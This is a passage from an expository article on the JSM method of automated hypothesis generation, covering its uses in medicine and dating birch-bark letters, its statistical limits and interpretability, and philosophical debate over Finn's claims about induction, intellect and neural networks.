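The same group also used the method to predict whether a patient needs a computed tomography (CT) scan. *Intelligent system for predicting the feasibility of using computed tomography* (Shesternikova, Finn and colleagues, 2022) dealt with patients who might have chronic pancreatitis or pancreatic cancer, which doctors need to tell apart. The group looked for hypotheses that persisted as the fact base grew, and published the resulting regularities with experts' ratings. These ratings help to show whether a regularity makes medical sense, but they do not measure how often the system would send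 the right patients for a scan.

The method also has uses outside medicine. RSUH lists pharmacology, robotics and the attribution of historical sources among them, and Gusakova and Okhlupina's *Intelligent DSM Systems as an Automated Support Tool for Scientific Research* describes a system for research on handwriting. Attribution requires a change in the method, because documents from one period may share no single feature, in which case their intersection is empty. To date birch-bark documents, which people in medieval Russian towns scratched on strips of bark, researchers therefore replaced the intersection of the examples' attributes with their union.

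Suppose two letters from one period have the features {p,q} and {q,r}. Their union is {p,q,r}, and a letter with the features {p,r} fits that period because all its features are in the union. If the union for another period is {q,r,s}, a letter with the features {q,r} fits both periods. The system then gives it a fifth type of value, ½, which means that the letter belongs to one period or the other but the evidence is insufficient to determine which.

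In this version, the abductive check is no longer a safeguard. Every example lies within the union it helped to form, so the hypotheses automatically explain all the examples and always pass the check. They therefore have to be tested on letters of known date that were not used to form them. Sidorov (2018), in *Estimating the age of birch bark manuscripts using computational paleography*, used a different method, based only on the shapes of the characters, and reported a mean error of 18.9 years, comparable to or better than that of human experts. Mean error would also be a suitable measure for the JSM method.

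### Limits

Shesternikova gives four conditions for using the method. The researcher must be able to define the similarity of examples formally, the fact base must contain both positive and negative examples, the fact base must contain causal dependencies, and some regularities must persist as more facts are added. The first two are easy to check in advance, but the other two concern what the researcher is trying to find out.

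The results depend on the choice of attributes. If the real cause is missing from the records, the program can find only attributes that accompany it. Measurements such as hormone levels must also be divided into ranges before the program can compare them, and two patients with nearly equal levels may fall into different ranges. Acar and colleagues note that the features a task needs are often unclear beforehand, and that the right way to divide continuous values depends on the task.

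Noise is a particular problem for the ban on counterexamples, because one misdiagnosed patient can eliminate a good hypothesis however many correct cases support it. But in the diabetes study, dropping the ban made nine out of ten predictions contradictory. Ziganshin, Salimonenko and colleagues (2021) still did without it in *New Approaches to the JSM Method in Obstetrics and Gynecology Research*, when they predicted pelvic organ prolapse in women who had given birth vaginally. They took a counterexample as a sign that the fact base needed to grow, and they also wanted to keep the number of rules small.

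Their fact base grew from 85 patients to 166, with 42 risk factors. Their algorithm adds a new patient's record if it raises the share of explained examples. If the share stays the same, the record is redundant, and if it falls, the researchers should revise the list of attributes. Surviving as the base grows is therefore a poor test of a hypothesis, because the cases most likely to overturn it lead the researchers to change the data instead.

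Ziganshin and colleagues also argue that the JSM method, unlike statistical methods and neural networks, works even on relatively small amounts of data. It can produce hypotheses from a few examples, but some of them will arise by chance. Suppose each of 40 attributes occurs at random in half of all patients and is unrelated to the disease. Two positive examples will share about ten attributes on average. The chance that a given negative example has all ten is 1 in 1,024, so even with 61 negative examples the ban would reject this meaningless hypothesis only about 6% of the time. The figures would differ in practice because real attributes are not independent, but they show that hypotheses can easily explain the initial examples, and that only predictions for new cases can expose the meaningless ones.

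The number of possible intersections also limits the method. Ignatov notes that, in the worst case, the number of formal concepts is 2 to the power of the number of objects or the number of attributes, whichever is smaller. For 38 positive examples with at least as many attributes, that is about 275 billion. Real data usually give far fewer, but Shesternikova identified the diabetes hypotheses by serial numbers that ran above 117 million, which suggests a very large set of candidates. Better algorithms avoid generating the same concept repeatedly, but they still have to list every concept.

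### Use in interpretable machine learning

Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to make models' predictions understandable to people. The JSM method suits this purpose because its hypotheses are short lists of attributes and because it can leave a case unclassified. Kwuida and Ignatov consider the option of leaving a case unclassified especially valuable in medicine and finance, where mistakes have serious consequences.

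One example of the method uses eight bank customers, four in the positive class and four in the negative. One positive hypothesis is a high salary. The negative hypotheses include secondary education alone, and being male with a low salary. A new applicant is a middle-aged man with secondary education and a low salary. He matches both of these negative hypotheses and no positive one, so the method classifies him as negative. The hypotheses explain this result but do not show how much each attribute contributed.

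To measure how much each attribute contributes, Kwuida and Ignatov use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. If the applicant's four attributes are added one at a time in random order, the credit goes to whichever attribute first completes a negative hypothesis. Secondary education gets it unless "male" and "low salary" have both come earlier, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its share is two thirds. "Male" and "low salary" get a sixth each, and "middle-aged" gets nothing. An exact calculation requires going through nearly all subsets of the attributes, so for records with many attributes researchers have to approximate it or group similar attributes.

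The same field has adopted stability, a measure first proposed for ranking JSM hypotheses. The stability of a hypothesis is the probability that, if each supporting example is kept with a probability of one half, the remaining examples still share exactly the same attributes. In the worked example, {a,b} has a stability of only ¼ because both positive examples have to remain. Data-mining researchers later rediscovered one such index and called it robustness.

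Classifiers based on formal concepts still use JSM hypotheses, often with changes. For example, when a case matches both positive and negative hypotheses, or neither, another rule such as a majority vote can decide it. Acar and colleagues propose an algorithm that runs such classifiers on different sets of features and learns how much weight to give each set. This addresses the problem of choosing attributes, but the number of possible feature sets also grows exponentially, so they recommend starting with small sets or those that experts consider important.

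## Finn's claims about induction and artificial intelligence

A JSM hypothesis that fits every example so far can still fail on the next one. This is a case of the problem of induction, and in 2013 Finn proposed a solution to it for intelligent systems. His broader view of AI is that machines can carry out one part of human thinking but can only support the other. A philosopher attacked his claim about induction at a conference on Finn's work, and later progress in neural networks casts doubt on parts of his broader view.

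### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the problem of induction in the late 1730s. If every patient so far with attributes a and b has had a certain disease, a doctor who infers that the next such patient will have it too is assuming that new cases resemble old ones. Logic alone cannot prove this assumption, because a break in the pattern would involve no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either. The assumption has often held in the past, but concluding from this that it will continue to hold relies on the same assumption. Hume thought that people generalize out of habit, without an argument that justifies it.

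Bertrand Russell agreed in 1946 that no one can infer the principle of induction from observed regularities without arguing in a circle. He concluded that science needs some principle that does not rest on experience.

### Finn's proposal for intelligent systems

Finn addressed what he called the "natural-scientific" problem of induction. He proposed that an intelligent system generate hypotheses by the JSM method and keep them in an open theory, one whose axioms only partly describe the subject and that can be extended with new facts and hypotheses. The system would also need explicit ways to assess the quality of its results.

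Finn addressed a narrower problem than Hume's question of what entitles anyone to generalize at all. He specified how a system can generalize, correct itself and measure how well it is doing.

Finn's short undated text *K.R. Popper and Logical Tools for Knowledge Discovery* related the JSM method to the ideas of Karl Popper. Popper held that scientists guess theories and then try to refute them, rather than inferring them from data. He described the growth of knowledge as a cycle that goes from a problem to a tentative theory, then to the elimination of errors and a new problem. Finn presented an intelligent system as a person and a machine going through this cycle together. The knowledge base supplies the tentative theory, and learning from positive and negative examples corrects the errors. He added that JSM reasoning automatically generates possible falsifiers, statements that would refute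 a hypothesis if true.

The comparison works well for the ban on counterexamples, because a negative example that contains {a,b} deductively refutes the statement "everything with a and b has the property". The comparison works less well for the earlier step, in which the program forms hypotheses from what the examples share, because Popper denied that any such rule leads from experience to theories.

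### Miller's objection

RSUH held the conference in June 2011. It covered Mill's ideas on induction and their place in cognitive research and AI, with Finn's theory of intelligent systems as its central theme. David Miller of the University of Warwick, a defender of Popper, spoke there. *Voprosy Filosofii* published Delir Lakhuti's Russian translation of Miller's paper in 2012.

Miller objected in *Machine Guessing* that any inference that is not deductive is either a plain guess or the application of a procedure that someone has guessed will suit the task. If the rule "look for what the positive examples share" is a guess, its results are conjectures too, even when a computer produces them quickly and consistently. Miller accepted that learning machines may be impressive engineering, but he thought they shed little light on Hume's problem, and he called the JSM method "methodologically inert".

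Part of Miller's case concerns how anyone generalizes from experience. Suppose an agent does something and a good result follows. To learn from this, the agent has to decide what type of action it was and what type of result. Every event belongs to countless types, and nothing in the event shows which of them matter. In the JSM method, the researcher makes much of this decision by choosing the attributes and dividing measurements into ranges before the program starts comparing examples. The same holds for other kinds of machine learning. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning has to draw on concepts or theory before it can infer anything. Miller's point therefore gives no reason to prefer a rival method to Finn's.

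Miller also argued that, for a premise to help, one would at least have to know in advance that some regularity connects a type of event on one definite list with a type of outcome on another. Shesternikova's condition that the fact base must contain causal dependencies is a similar assumption. If it is true, and the real cause is among the recorded attributes, counterexamples can narrow down the candidate causes by deduction. But the examples cannot prove the assumption, so Hume's problem returns as the question of why anyone should accept it.

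Finn appeals to abduction, but the term is ambiguous, as Miller pointed out. Some philosophers use it for inventing a hypothesis, and others for choosing among existing ones. Peirce meant the first when he wrote that abduction merely suggests that something may be so. Abduction in the JSM method is closer to the second, because the program already has the hypotheses when it checks whether they explain the initial examples. It can therefore give a reason for keeping a hypothesis, but it does not generate new ones.

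Popper held that there can be no good reasons for expecting a theory to succeed in practice, and the philosopher Elie Zahar inferred that Popper had let irrationality into technology. Miller replied that Zahar was judging Popper by a demand for justification that Popper had rejected. In Miller's view, people are rational to the extent that they criticize their guesses, whether or not they can justify them. This answer is consistent, but it offers little to a doctor who must act on one of two unrefuted hypotheses. Finn's quality measures are meant for such choices.

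As a justification of induction, Finn's 2013 proposal does not overcome the objection. Rules for assessing hypotheses are also procedures, and Miller would call them guesses for the same reason. Finn could reply that a working system does not need a general justification, only rules whose results people can inspect and correct. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but Finn could not then claim to have answered Hume.

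### What the method can do without an answer to Hume

A JSM program mostly calculates on a finite set of records, and the results are correct whatever happens in the future. Even what Finn and Shesternikova call an "empirical law" is a hypothesis that kept its truth value across fact bases that researchers have already collected. A scientist without any confidence in a hypothesis can still use it to choose the next experiment.

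Prediction depends on an answer to Hume's problem of induction, or on an assumption in place of one. A doctor who expects the next patient to fit a hypothesis because it has survived testing assumes that this patient resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. A good record of predictions does not remove the assumption, because the record also covers only past cases.

Formal learning theory takes a middle course between justifying induction and giving up on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces this tradition to Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. Its adherents study how reliably methods achieve a given end, rather than looking for one universal inductive method. This approach can be applied to the JSM method, where a finite list of attributes allows only finitely many candidate hypotheses. If every false candidate eventually meets a counterexample,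 the ban will in time remove them all, but the researcher cannot tell from the data when this has happened.

With a stronger assumption, that the fact base is a random sample of patients from a single population, we can calculate how much data is enough. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no attributes, and a hypothesis counts as bad if more than 10% of the population match it but lack the property. A particular bad hypothesis has a probability of less than 0.9ⁿ of meeting no counterexample among n patients. There are 2⁴⁰ possible hypotheses, so the probability that any bad one survives is less than 2⁴⁰ × 0.9ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% once n reaches 292, nearly twice the 153 patients in the largest fact base of the diabetes study.

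The computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed this kind of reasoning under the name "probably approximately correct" learning. It does not solve Hume's problem of induction, because the doctor still has to assume that the next patient comes from the same population. But that assumption is now specific enough to question. For example, the guarantee no longer applies if the hospital begins to admit a different group of patients.

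### Four kinds of intellect

Finn set out his broader view of AI in his 2021 book and in the interview about it. Morozov began by asking why AI should have to wait for a theory of intellect, when Newton's law works even though physicists still argue about the nature of gravity. Finn answered that physics has the mathematics it needs, whereas no universal mathematics exists for imitating human reasoning. He expected that without theoretical research, engineers would improve existing technologies and spread them more widely, but not create anything qualitatively new. He warned that so many practical successes could give the illusion that a golden age of AI had arrived.

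He wanted research to start by clarifying what intellect is, and he distinguished four kinds:

- **Theoretical intellect** is the most productive kind. Finn compared it to what the psychologist Max Wertheimer called "productive thinking".
- **Common-sense intellect** is in some ways harder to describe. Researchers could simplify a model of theoretical intellect and add a small base of everyday facts, or they could study by experiment how different groups of people behave.
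- **Pathological intellect** is what results when the ideal intellect breaks down. Finn thought that modelling it would help psychiatrists to understand mental illness.
- **Artistic intellect** is the kind that he doubted anyone could automate.

Morozov pointed out that auction houses already sold paintings made by AI and that professional musicians could not tell AI compositions from human ones. Finn called such works imitations. He compared them to the program AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2015. He said its makers had processed an enormous amount of information without finding a law of how solutions arise. This is a fair point about explanation, since people can build a program that produces good pictures without learning how creativity works, but it is a weaker reply to Morozov, who had asked about the works themselves.

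Finn wanted a theory he called exact epistemology, a formal account of how to represent knowledge and obtain more of it. He did not expect it to come from neuroscience. When Morozov mentioned the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin, who had hoped for a complete model of the brain by 2024, Finn replied that present-day science cannot explain how the brain gives rise to knowledge. He therefore thought AI should study intellect through the abilities people show when they think.

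### Understanding, reason and the partner system

To decide which of these abilities a machine could have, Finn turned to Immanuel Kant, who divided cognition into intuition (in the sense of direct perception), understanding and reason. Finn treated understanding and reason as the two sides of theoretical intellect:

| | Understanding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of knowledge | Declarative (what is the case) and procedural (how to do something) | Conceptual |
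| Typical abilities | Finding what is essential in data, choosing relevant premises, reasoning, explaining, arguing for decisions, learning | Formulating principles, turning vague ideas into concepts |
| Role of the machine | Carries it out | Supports it |

Finn held that no one can formalize intention, intuition, initiative, imagination or reflection, and that a machine cannot model how a vague idea becomes a concept unless a person takes part. He concluded that the main product of AI is a partner human-machine system. In the JSM method, for example, the program compares hundreds of case histories, while people choose the attributes, judge whether the hypotheses make medical sense and decide what to change when the examples remain unexplained.

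Finn's argument has a gap because the lack of a formal account of an ability does not show that a machine cannot have it. His conclusion would follow if programmers had to write down every step, as they do for a JSM program. But a neural network adjusts itself to examples and can acquire skills for which nobody has written rules. AlphaGo, for example, won without any law of how solutions arise, by Finn's own account.

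Finn also used "intelligent" in a strict sense. Morozov proposed that a robot would be intelligent if it noticed its battery running low and found its own way to a socket. Finn said that such a robot would be running an AI system but would not be intelligent, because it could only recognize a state and react to it. He said he laughed at heads of laboratories who claimed to be "applying artificial intelligence", and compared this to the idea that mathematics is at work in a cash register. He regarded AI as a field of research, and many of the products called AI as simply computing systems.

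Finn spoke only briefly about policy. He cited the Russian president's October 2019 decree on the development of AI, which calls for support of fundamental research. In the interview, he made claims about what AI can do but did not discuss its safety.

Tarasov's review of the book was sympathetic. He based his discussion of AI's foundations on exact epistemology and a modified version of Howard Gardner's hexagon, a diagram of how the cognitive sciences are related. He gave Finn's three-valued logic and four-valued logics of argumentation an important role in work on how machines could understand meaning. He also took up Finn's proposals for education and argued that engineers, as well as scholars in the humanities, need methods of plausible reasoning, above all the JSM method. The review is evidence that a fellow specialist found the programme useful, but Tarasov discussed its foundations,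 not how well the resulting systems perform.

### Neural networks

In 2021 Finn called neural networks a powerful tool with very useful results, but said that they implement only two intellectual abilities, recognition and learning. He said they don't help people identify the cause of a phenomenon or turn a vague idea into a concept.

The JSM method has an advantage over a typical neural network in studying causes, though a smaller one than Finn suggested. A doctor can read and test a JSM hypothesis, whereas a network usually bases its prediction on many numerical weights that no one can read in this way. But both learn from examples, and with either one, something that merely accompanies the cause can be mistaken for the cause itself.

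Finn's statement that neural networks only recognize and learn no longer holds. In July 2025 a version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's language model, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Language models are neural networks, and writing these proofs requires several abilities that Finn assigned to understanding, such as choosing relevant premises and reasoning from them.

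Finn could reply that the Olympiad's setters had stated the problems exactly, so the model did not have to turn a vague idea into a concept. He could also repeat what he said about Go, that a solution is not an explanation of how solutions arise. But this second reply would fit any success. If every new achievement counts as imitation, no result could show that a machine had exercised reason, and the claim would fail Popper's test of falsifiability, which Finn admired.
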